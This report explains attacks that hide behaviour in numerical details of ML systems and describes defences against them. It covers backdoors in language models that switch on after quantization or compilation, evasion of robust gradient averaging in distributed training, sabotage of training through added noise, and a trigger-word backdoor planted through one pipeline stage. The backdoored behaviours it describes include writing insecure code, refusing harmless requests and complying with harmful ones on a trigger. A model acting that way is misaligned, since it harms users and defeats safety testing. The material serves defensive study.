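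3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, and move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. This is projected gradient descent applied to weights instead of pixels.

The finished model behaves well, but quantizing it restores the malicious version from the first stage. The attacker can target several quantization methods at once by keeping each weight within the range that works for all of them.

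The table shows how often the models misbehaved before and after quantization. LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method, while FP4 and NF4 are 4-bit methods. Users can run all three on their own machines without training data.

| Malicious behaviour | Model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | StarCoder-3b | 17.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-2 | 2.0% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 77.8% |
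| Refuses harmless requests | Phi-2 | 0.67% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma-2b | 0.73% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.13% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0.13% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.27% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |

The attack worked with all three methods, and none of them was consistently safest. Phi-3-mini had been through safety training, which did not protect it. The full-precision version could even look better than the original. Before the attack, 21.8% of Phi-2's code samples were insecure, compared with 2.0% in the attacked version, so a user who cared about security might have preferred it. (The tests covered four types of vulnerability in Python.)

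These experiments used small models with at most 7 billion weights. They did not include quantization methods that adjust the rounding to fit example data. Later attacks cover more formats and need less access:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, a paper mainly about compilation, cite a 2025 attack on GGUF, the file format mentioned earlier.
- *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers a publisher who offers a model for military or analytical work. The malicious behaviour resembles an ordinary weakness of the model, so users may not suspect an attack.
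- *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) points out that earlier attacks required control of the full model or the quantization software. As its title indicates, the new attack needs only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust.

The most direct check is to run safety tests on the quantized model, in the format people will use. Egashira and colleagues recommend this to users and to platforms that host models, and noted in 2024 that the platforms were not doing it. A few tests would be enough to detect the attacks in the table. Even at the lowest rate, 23.4%, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 20 harmless requests would be refused. A backdoor that also needs a secret trigger, or one that looks like an ordinary weakness, would be much harder to find.

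Another defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which moves many out of the ranges the attacker chose. In Phi-2, those ranges were about 0.00075 wide on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of the 8-bit model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%, without reducing its programming score. Noise ten times weaker left most of the code insecure, and noise ten times stronger ruined the model's programming ability. Egashira and colleagues tested this on only one model and one quantization method, and warn that noise could have effects their benchmarks did not measure.

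*ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the quantized model using the full-precision version as a reference. The defender runs both on a small set of harmless examples and corrects internal differences caused by quantization. The defender doesn't have to know whether there is a backdoor or what it does. But the method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so it doesn't protect against a model that is malicious in both forms.

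### When compilation changes the answer

A compiler may merge a language model's operations or reorder additions, which slightly changes the results. These changes are much smaller than those from quantization, but Wang and colleagues still trained models that answer correctly before compilation and incorrectly after it, without changing the compiler.

The first attack targets one chosen prompt. Suppose a model labels a film review, scoring "Positive" at 7.300001 and "Negative" at 7.300000. If compilation reduces the difference by 0.000002, the answer changes. The attacker trains the model until the two scores are nearly tied, and stops when the uncompiled version is right and the compiled one is wrong. In one test, this balancing step alone succeeded 62.5% of the time.

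The second attack works on any prompt that contains a trigger. Suppose the trigger produces an activation of 5.000000 before compilation and 5.000004 after it. The attacker makes the model subtract 5, which leaves 0 before compilation and 0.000004 after it, then trains the later layers to turn this difference into a different answer. Murray's altered networks also subtract a large number to expose a tiny rounding error.

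Wang and colleagues tested the second attack on four models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Each model had to choose between two answers, such as whether a medical treatment was safe or unsafe. After compilation with Inductor, PyTorch's standard compiler, the trigger produced the malicious answer in about 90% of cases on average, ranging from 70% to 100% depending on the model and task. Before compilation, the models answered about 93% of the same prompts correctly. Without the trigger, they answered every prompt correctly both before and after compilation.

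The evidence that the attack works under a second compilation setting, CUDAGraphs, is much weaker. The paper's text gives an average success rate of about 74%, but the figures in its table average 61%. The table also shows that the models answered only 58% of triggered prompts correctly before compilation, which is not much better than guessing between two options. Running a model attacked for Inductor with CUDAGraphs instead, without retraining it, reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 34.4%. An attacker may therefore need to know which compiler the victim will use.

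Someone who can only type a prompt also has no direct way to supply the trigger, because it consists of numbers inserted after the model has converted the prompt's words into numbers. The first attack avoids this problem, but the attacker has to prepare each prompt separately.

The paper's example of a model losing its safety training is less clear than its classification results. Before compilation, the model apologised and refused a request for help with hacking, but then offered a strategy anyway. The team counted this as a refusal. After compilation, the model began with "Sure" and offered the same strategy.

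Safety tests on an uncompiled model can't catch these attacks. The operator should test the compiled version with the hardware, compiler and settings that customers will use. But those tests may not include the chosen prompt or the trigger, so Wang and colleagues recommend using the configuration that passed the tests as a reference and looking for large differences in the compiled model's output. An operator could do this by running a sample of real requests through both versions. Some differences will occur without an attack, because any model can have two nearly tied tokens.

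The paper also proposes adding noise to the inputs, changing the batch size, changing the number format and training the model a little more. It concludes that the extra training works but gives no figures to support this.

### Rounding errors that make a model look robust

Rounding can also make a model's gradient useless, as many failed defences did, and this can mislead a researcher who tests the model by attacking it.

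*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The model converts its scores into probabilities, and the gradient depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If there are two labels and the correct one's score is 20 higher, 1 − p is about 0.000000002. FP32 can't represent a number that close to 1, so it rounds p to exactly 1. This makes 1 − p zero, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct label's score disappears.

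With two labels, this happens in FP32 once the lead exceeds about 17. At much larger leads, the rest of the gradient becomes too small to store and becomes zero too. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a small gradient would not matter by itself. Rounding causes trouble when it changes or removes those signs.

The remedy is to rescale the scores before computing the loss:

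loss = cross-entropy of (T × scores ÷ lead)

With T = 1, the correct label's lead is always 1. In the example, 1 − p becomes about 0.27, which FP32 can store accurately. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which label scores highest, so the attack still targets the same classifier. An earlier version of this method set T to 1 because that worked in experiments, while Yu and colleagues derive the best value from theory. They report that their version finds more adversarial examples than several other losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

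A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but makes the leads 100 times larger, which could make a simple gradient attack fail. To check for this, a tester can repeat the attack with rescaled scores. If the model's accuracy under attack falls, the first result was too high. Repeating the attack in a 64-bit format also helps, but p still rounds to 1 once the lead exceeds about 37. The tester can also try an attack that uses no gradients, such as the one in AutoAttack.

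## What do accidental hardware errors do to a model in training?

Training a large language model uses thousands of processors for weeks or months, and occasionally one of them returns a wrong number without reporting an error. These accidents matter for security because they show how much random damage training can tolerate, and because a deliberate error might be mistaken for an accidental one.

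### How a wrong result goes unnoticed

A defect in a chip, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a circuit that is slightly too slow, can make some calculations come out wrong. Often the errors occur only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch these errors, because it only checks that data has not changed since the processor stored it. If the processor computes 1.4 instead of 1.5, the memory adds check bits that match 1.4 and later finds nothing wrong. According to *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, error-correcting codes and similar checks on network traffic do not cover every part of an accelerator.

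Manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than a few minutes, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). Some chips also develop faults after passing these tests. On one of Google's server platforms, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines that the company eventually identified.

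### How common these errors are

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres are defective, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million can silently corrupt results, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. The team considers these numbers lower bounds. Defective accelerators running training jobs produced a median of one wrong result per 1,100 hours of checked running time.

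Google, Meta and ByteDance have published figures on hardware errors during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites the figures from Google and Meta, and *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives ByteDance's.

| Training | Published | Silent errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | 2023 | One event every week or two (estimate) |
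| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Six interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,000 GPUs |
| ByteDance, production jobs | 2026 | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours |

On 10,000 GPUs, ByteDance's rate would mean an incident about every eight days, similar to the other two rates. But Meta's figure covers only errors that interrupted the job. Three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused an obvious failure, such as a NaN loss, so an operator who counts only failures may miss most of the errors.

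### What faulty chips produce

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. They forced single wires to stay at 0 or 1 while the simulated chip ran 63 small programs, and collected about 600 million corrupted values. About 51% of these were zero, 1% were NaN or infinity, and 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. A check for NaN and infinity would therefore miss nearly all the corrupted values. Most of the ordinary-looking numbers had several flipped bits, and exponent bits flipped least often.

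Zeros are common because a fault in the chip's control logic can stop a calculation, which leaves the output memory at its initial value of zero. Such faults often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units.

Real faults are also erratic. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ but occasionally gave a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs were in certain ranges, so a standard test with other inputs could easily miss them.

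### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently corrupted data. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the fault.

In one test, three of the machines made no errors in the layers the team monitored, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in its attention layers wrong. Some values were off by more than 100 times the correct number. Even so, the gradients were nearly right. With all the gradients treated as one long vector, the norm (length) of the error was never more than 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient.

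When the team let the errors accumulate, the loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights slowly diverged from the healthy machine's weights. The rate of divergence was similar on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error only starts the divergence and training then amplifies it.

Hardware errors can change a model's weights without making the model worse. The team fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, models trained on faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on up to 42% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently changed even more answers, 57%. The faulty machines' models had accuracies between 34.5% and 38.6%, compared with 37.2% for the healthy machine's model.

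Fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, was less stable, and the loss spiked on several machines. On two of them, the loss recovered and the finished models were normal. On a third, the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right.

### Why exponent bits matter most

Nobody can control when a defective chip fails, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created faults artificially in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Their tool flipped a chosen bit of a number just before a GPU multiplied it, then restored the number. They trained models with the LLaMA architecture in BF16 on a single GPU.

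In the first experiment, a model with 60 million weights trained for 1,000 steps, with faults in about a tenth of them. (In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the software updates the weights once.)

| Bit that flips (BF16) | Effect on the number | Effect on the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Becomes negative or positive | None measurable |
| Any mantissa bit | Changes by a factor of at most 1.5 | None measurable |
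| Three lowest exponent bits | Changes by a factor of 2, 4 or 16 | None measurable |
| Next two exponent bits | Changes by a factor of 256 or 65,536 | Higher loss |
| Three highest exponent bits | Changes by a factor of 2³², 2⁶⁴ or 2¹²⁸ | NaN |

Small errors have little effect because each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. If 10,000 products each have a size of about 1 and a random sign, their sum is typically about 100 in size. Changing one product by half then shifts the sum by 0.5%, which training tolerates because gradients already vary much more than that from one batch to the next. Multiplying that product by 65,536 instead makes the sum about 650 times too large.

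The harm also depends on when the fault occurs. A network computes its output and the loss in the forward pass, then the gradients in the backward pass. In a second experiment, faults in the forward pass sometimes made the loss jump briefly, but almost all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass, which directly corrupt the gradients. These faults raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

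The damage also depends on how often faults occur. The final loss was 4.30 without faults and 7.38 when one sensitive backward operation had a fault at every training step. It was 4.77 with a fault at one step in 10, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000. Altenbernd and colleagues describe these as stress tests, because real hardware fails far less often.

### Why some errors fade and others last

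Developers usually limit the effect of large gradients by clipping. If the gradient norm exceeds a limit, the software scales all the gradients down until the norm equals the limit. For example, if the limit is 1 and the norm is 2, clipping halves every gradient. If a fault raises the norm to 10¹⁹, clipping reduces the correct gradients almost to zero, and if the norm is infinite, it reduces them to exactly zero. The norm can be infinite even when every gradient is finite, because FP32 can't store the square of a number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The batch is then wasted, and in a job that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste that step for all of them.

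The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, can prolong the effect. The Berlin team used AdamW, which in each step changes a weight by roughly

learning rate × m / √v

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v a running average of its square. In this experiment, the latest gradient counted for 10% of m and 0.1% of v. Suppose the gradient is always 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate in each step. If a fault raises the gradient to 1,000 for one step, m becomes about 101 and √v about 32, and the weight moves roughly three times too far. Fifty steps later, m has fallen to about 1.5 but √v is still about 31, so the weight moves at only a twentieth of its normal speed. In a test without clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite, which stopped training completely.

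In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared errors in different parts of two small language models. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on other tokens, hardly affected the loss at first but left the largest lasting difference of any errors in the forward pass. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger spikes that faded as training continued.

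Attention converts the scores it computes from queries and keys into proportions that add up to 1, so an error that makes a score enormous can't produce an enormous activation. It can still make the model draw on the wrong token and learn from the wrong information.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin finding that forward faults do little lasting harm. One reason may be that Xia and colleagues corrupted very many values at once. They could also detect smaller effects, because the final loss in their fault-free runs varied by less than 0.0005, compared with about 0.006 in the Berlin baseline.

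Both teams found the backward pass vulnerable, partly because gradients are small. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, and small numbers tend to have more zeros in the high exponent bits. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the exponent field 01101011 in BF16. Flipping the fourth bit from the left to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536.

Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount, and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. In the example, the exponent field becomes 01111010. Flipping the same bit now divides the gradient by 65,536, so the error only removes that gradient's contribution. This method alone reduced the rise in Llama 3.2-1B's perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07 when ten values were corrupted at a time, but it was not enough when 100,000 were.

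### How operators detect the errors

Lei and colleagues report that a single fault caused clear spikes in the loss and gradient norm of a ByteDance training job on around 10,000 GPUs. ByteDance removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

Alarms on the loss or gradient norm can catch an incident like this, but both measures also spike in normal training, and many errors cause no spike. In tests by Xia and colleagues on Llama 3.2-1B, corrupting ten values at a time raised perplexity by about 4, with or without a loss-spike alarm. With 100,000 corrupted at a time, the alarm prevented a complete collapse, but perplexity still rose by 27.6.

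Repeating the step can show whether a spike came from a fault. If the software fixes the order of every addition, a healthy GPU gets exactly the same result each time. A spike caused by unusual training data will therefore recur, while one caused by an intermittent fault usually won't. But repeating every step would double the computation, so operators need a way to choose which steps to repeat.

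The Berlin detector looks for unusual changes to the weights. It measures the typical size of the update in whichever group of weights changed most, and flags a step if

jump in update size > usual jump / (α × √(rise in gradient norm))

The usual jump is an average from the start of training, and α sets the detector's sensitivity. With α = 0.05, the detector flags a step in which the gradient norm rises by 1 only if the jump is more than 20 times the usual size. If the norm rises by 100, a jump twice the usual size is enough. The detector also flags any step with an infinite or NaN norm. The software then repeats any flagged step.

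Altenbernd and colleagues tested the detector on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, trained for 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps. Without the detector, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and the largest model's final loss was 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. With the detector, its final loss was 3.26, and training was about 1% slower. The test favoured the detector, however, because the faults were in the two operations where they did the most damage, and the team switched off the faults while repeating a step.

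ByteDance's AEGIS system checks individual calculations instead. One check adds up the outputs of a matrix multiplication in two ways and compares the totals. Suppose the two-weight network from the start has a second output, with weights 1 and 2. The inputs 2 and 1 then give outputs of 1 and 4, which add up to 5. The second way is to add the weights for each input first, which gives 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 and −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. Multiplying these sums by the inputs gives the same total, 2 × 1.75 + 1 × 1.5 = 5. If the GPU returns 0.9 instead of 1 for the first output, the outputs add up to 4.9 and the totals no longer match.

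Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. ByteDance found that an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be as easy to detect from outputs already rounded to BF16 as from the GPU's internal FP32 sums, so AEGIS uses the FP32 sums. If the difference is still suspicious, AEGIS saves a small part of the calculation, repeats it when the GPU is idle, and reports an error only if the results differ.

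A second check uses work that GPUs already repeat. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. Both versions should be identical, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The table gives the published rates. The last two rows describe a check by Xia and colleagues that measures how much activations grow across a layer on each GPU and compares this with the median for the other GPUs.

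| Method | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPU maker's diagnostic tests | 6 of 8 faulty machines | Not given |
| AEGIS | 0 of the same 8 machines | 3 probable ones among 21 unconfirmed warnings |
| Berlin detector, α = 0.05 | Varies with the type of fault | None in training without faults |
| Comparison across GPUs, Llama 3.2-1B | 31 of 48 small faults, 7 of 48 large ones | None in 200 steps |
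| Comparison across GPUs, Qwen3-0.6B | 41 of 48 small faults, 16 of 48 large ones | None in 200 steps |

The comparison in the first two rows favours AEGIS, because the eight machines had passed diagnostic tests before they went into service. ByteDance knows of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed in production, where the errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor. The total number of misses is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of silent errors.

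AEGIS also issues unconfirmed warnings when one GPU's results look very different from the others'. Of the 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspicious GPU whose fault ByteDance could not reproduce in offline tests. Three came from different GPUs early in training and were probably false alarms. Lei and colleagues do not explain the remaining warning.

Seeing no false alarms in 200 steps is weak evidence that a long training run would have few, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The Berlin detector also did worse when Xia and colleagues re-tested it on Llama 3.2-1B. For small faults, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 2.49, and it slowed training by 12%. For large faults, which are easier to detect, it kept the rise to 1.25. Xia and colleagues' own full method kept the rise below 0.2 in both cases, but they had designed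 it around the faults they injected.

### Why random faults say little about chosen ones

Training survives most accidental errors because they seldom hit the most important bits and push the weights in different directions, so they largely cancel out. An attacker can choose errors that hit those bits and all push the weights the same way, so that they add up like the tiny pixel changes in an adversarial example. Training can tolerate a gradient error of 5.1% from a faulty machine, but this doesn't show that it would tolerate a deliberate error of the same size.

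It also matters which bits are flipped. Sign flips had no measurable effect on the final loss in the Berlin experiment, but a few well-chosen sign flips can ruin a finished model, as described earlier. The detection rates in the table apply only to random faults. Several of these methods work by detecting sudden jumps or unusually large values, which a deliberate error doesn't have to cause.

A failed check shows that a result was wrong, but not why. AEGIS once raised an alarm because of a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Defective chips often fail again, and ByteDance reproduced all the hardware incidents that AEGIS confirmed. But Google's suppliers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the chips they received for analysis, according to Mitra and colleagues. An error that never recurs is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and if an attacker's errors all come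 from one machine, they could be mistaken for those of a defective chip.

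## Can an attacker spoil a training run with small errors?

In the simplest way of splitting training across many machines, a server sends the current weights to the machines, called workers. Each worker computes an update from its own share of the data, and the server averages the updates and applies the result. A company that owns every machine mostly has to worry about accidents, but some projects train on strangers' machines, and a few of those strangers may be hostile.

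### Why one worker can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single hostile worker can make the average come out at any value. An attacker who knows what the other workers will send only has to report

report = (number of workers × desired average) − sum of the other reports

Suppose ten workers compute these updates for one weight: 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker takes over one of the workers that computed 1.1 and wants to change the average to −5, so the ten reports must add up to −50. The other nine add up to 8.9, so the attacker sends −50 − 8.9 = −58.9. Giving some workers more influence than others doesn't prevent this attack, because the proof covers every weighted sum in which no worker's report is multiplied by zero.

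The server can use the median instead, which is also 1.0 when everyone is honest. The report of −58.9 lowers it to 0.85, and a report of minus one million would lower it no further. As long as more than half of the workers are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest reports.

Researchers have proposed several rules that work in a similar way:

- The trimmed mean drops extreme reports for each weight and averages the rest.
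- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, treats each worker's report on all the weights as one long vector. It uses the single vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others.
- Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of reports, then takes a trimmed mean of that group.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the reports in batches, takes the geometric median of the batch averages, and proves that this tolerates just under half of the workers being hostile.

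All of them rely on hostile reports looking different from honest ones.

### Staying within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that hostile reports don't have to look different. Honest workers disagree with each other because they train on different data, and an attacker can hide a shift inside that disagreement. The attack has three steps:

1. Estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each weight. The attacker can do this from the hostile workers' own data, without seeing anyone else's.
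2. Work out how many honest workers must happen to lie even further out than the hostile reports for those reports to become the median. Use the normal distribution to find the largest shift at which that many probably will.
3. Have every hostile worker send the same shifted value.

In the ten-worker example, suppose the attacker controls the four workers that computed 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. From those four numbers alone, the attacker estimates an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, both exactly right. Six workers make a majority, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values are further below the average than the one it reports. Two is a fifth of the ten workers, and in a normal distribution a fifth of values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average. So the four hostile workers all report 1.0 − 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58.

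| Rule | All ten honest | One report of −58.9 | Four reports of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.83 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

A report of 0.58 doesn't stand out, since one honest worker sent 0.3. But four such reports move the median much further than the wild report did, and the median now does worse than the plain average.

The formula slightly overestimates the shift available to the attacker. The attacker needs two honest workers to lie further out, and the formula counts them as a fifth of all ten workers, although only the six honest ones can lie further out by chance. In this example, only one of them does. In the paper's own example, 24 of 50 workers are hostile and the attacker again needs two honest workers further out. The formula gives a shift of 1.75 standard deviations, but on average only about one of the 26 honest workers would be that far from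 the centre.

A shift in the same direction every round matters more than its size suggests, because it accumulates. If the median is 0.41 too low in every round, the error adds up to 41 after 100 rounds. The random error in an average of ten honest reports is about 0.16 per round, and because it changes sign, it typically adds up to about 1.6. In practice, the honest updates would grow to counteract the drift. But honest updates also shrink as a model gets close to its best weights, while the disagreement between workers remains. If the honest average had fallen to 0.3 with the same spread, the hostile workers would report −0.12 and the median would be −0.11, so the weight would move the wrong way.

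Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. In a model with a million weights, every honest report is far from the average on at least some weights. A hostile report that is off by 0.84 standard deviations on every weight is closer to the average overall than a typical honest report, and the hostile reports are also identical to each other. Krum therefore tends to select a hostile report and use it for the whole model.

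Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small CIFAR-10 network with about a million weights, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A fifth of the workers were hostile and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The reported falls in accuracy must be percentages of that 59.6%, because a fall of 66 percentage points would make the accuracy negative.

| Rule | Reported fall | Accuracy this implies |
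|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

In another test, Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's reports by one standard deviation, and accuracy fell to 20.9%. Accuracy with Krum was almost the same, which suggests that Krum chose a hostile report in nearly every round.

These shifts were larger than the paper's formula allows, which is only about 0.6 standard deviations for the 12 hostile workers out of 51 in its main setup. The experiments show that larger shifts do damage, but they don't show that the formula gives the largest shift a server would accept.

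The same approach can plant a backdoor. With 12 of 51 workers hostile and a target shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the CIFAR-10 network learned to give a chosen label to images with a bright square in the corner. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of such images under the three robust rules, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on only 7.3% of images. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single extreme report defeats it, and an attacker can have one worker send that report while the rest make small shifts.

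### How much error robust averaging still allows

Rules that treat each weight separately let an attacker shift each one a little, and the shifts add up over the whole model. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, give the largest possible error, leaving out constants, as

√(share of hostile workers × number of weights) × spread of honest reports

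For a fifth of the workers and a million weights, this limit is about 450 times the spread. Stronger rules check every direction in which the reports could vary, not just one weight at a time. They find the direction in which the reports vary most and remove the reports that lie far out along it. The limit then no longer depends on the number of weights and falls to about 0.45 times the spread.

Finding that direction exactly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of weights, or about 10¹⁸ for a million weights. Practical versions of the defence therefore divide the model into small chunks and protect each one separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, that causes nearly the largest possible error in every chunk. With a fifth of the reports corrupted, HiDRA cut model accuracy from above 80% to below 10% in several cases, while earlier attacks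 reduced it by less than 5%.

Choudhary and colleagues thought the computational obstacle would be hard to get around in general. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule called RandEigen that is meant to get around it. According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses the rule, RandEigen's running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, and its error limit is provably close to the best possible. But even the best possible limit is above zero, so an attacker can still cause error up to the limit in every round.

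Another approach, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), has each worker send a running average of its gradients over many rounds. Averaging partly cancels random disagreement but not a consistent shift. If the newest gradient counts for a tenth of the running average, the standard deviation in the ten-worker example falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, so a shift of 0.84 standard deviations falls from 0.42 to about 0.10. The server also clips each report so no worker can pull the result more than a fixed distance from the starting point. This combination did well against the attack of Baruch and colleagues until *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned the attack around the clipping.

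Robust rules can also do harm when nobody is hostile, because a worker with unusual but valuable data looks much like an attacker. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that if most workers hold data about one class, the median will probably reflect that class and not the others.

### Noise from compromised training software

An attacker who compromises the training software doesn't need to control any workers. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) mainly use compromised software to plant backdoors and steal training settings, but they also test sabotage meant to make the finished model 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate. The owner then pays for the whole run and has no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

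The attacker might be a trusted engineer, or someone who has tampered with a library the developer installs. The attacker's code can read and change the gradients while the model trains, but the attacker doesn't know the training data or the model's design or settings, and can't see its test accuracy. The code adds random noise to the gradients only in the later part of training, when too little learning remains to correct the damage.

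Rahaman and colleagues trained three image networks on each of three datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the images.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (standard deviation between seeds) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.7% (0.2) | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.4% (0.1) | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91.8% (0.1) | 2.5 |
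| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% (0.1) | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.1% (0.3) | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 70.8% (0.4) | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.8% (0.2) | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.6% (0.5) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 67.2% (0.4) | 1.5 |

The average loss was 1.4 points, and five of the nine cases reached the target of at least one point. The paper says that the deeper ResNet-50 resists the attack better than ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 lost more on both CIFAR datasets. The strength of the noise also differed between the two networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of depth. The ImageNet runs only fine-tuned pretrained networks on part of the validation images, so they don't show what would happen in a full training run.

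Rahaman and colleagues say that the accuracy losses fall within the natural variation between runs, but that depends on which runs a developer compares. In seven of the nine cases, the loss was at least three times the standard deviation between clean runs with the same settings, so a developer with several such runs would probably notice it. Those standard deviations are rough, though, because they come from only three seeds. A developer normally has only one run and doesn't know how accurate a clean one would have been. Results also vary with choices such as the learning rate, so a model that learns normally for most of the run and then levels off a point or two low looks as if it was trained with slightly bad settings.

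Alarms for sudden jumps in the loss or gradients are unlikely to help, because Rahaman and colleagues saw only a gradual drift.

### When each machine holds part of the model

In the setups described so far, every worker holds a copy of the whole model. Many language models are too large for that, so developers divide the layers into stages and give each worker one stage. Activations pass forward from stage to stage, and gradients pass back. If only one worker holds a stage, the server has no other reports to compare with that worker's, so it can't use robust averaging.

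Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, use this arrangement to plant a backdoor while a group of strangers fine-tunes an open language model. The attacker holds one stage in the middle, and sees neither the text that goes in nor the text that comes out. The attack has two parts:

1. Before the shared training begins, the attacker takes the same public model and trains only that one stage, so that the model answers harmful requests when they contain a trigger word. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the change the attacker wants to make.
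2. During the shared training, the attacker adds this difference to the stage a tenth at a time.

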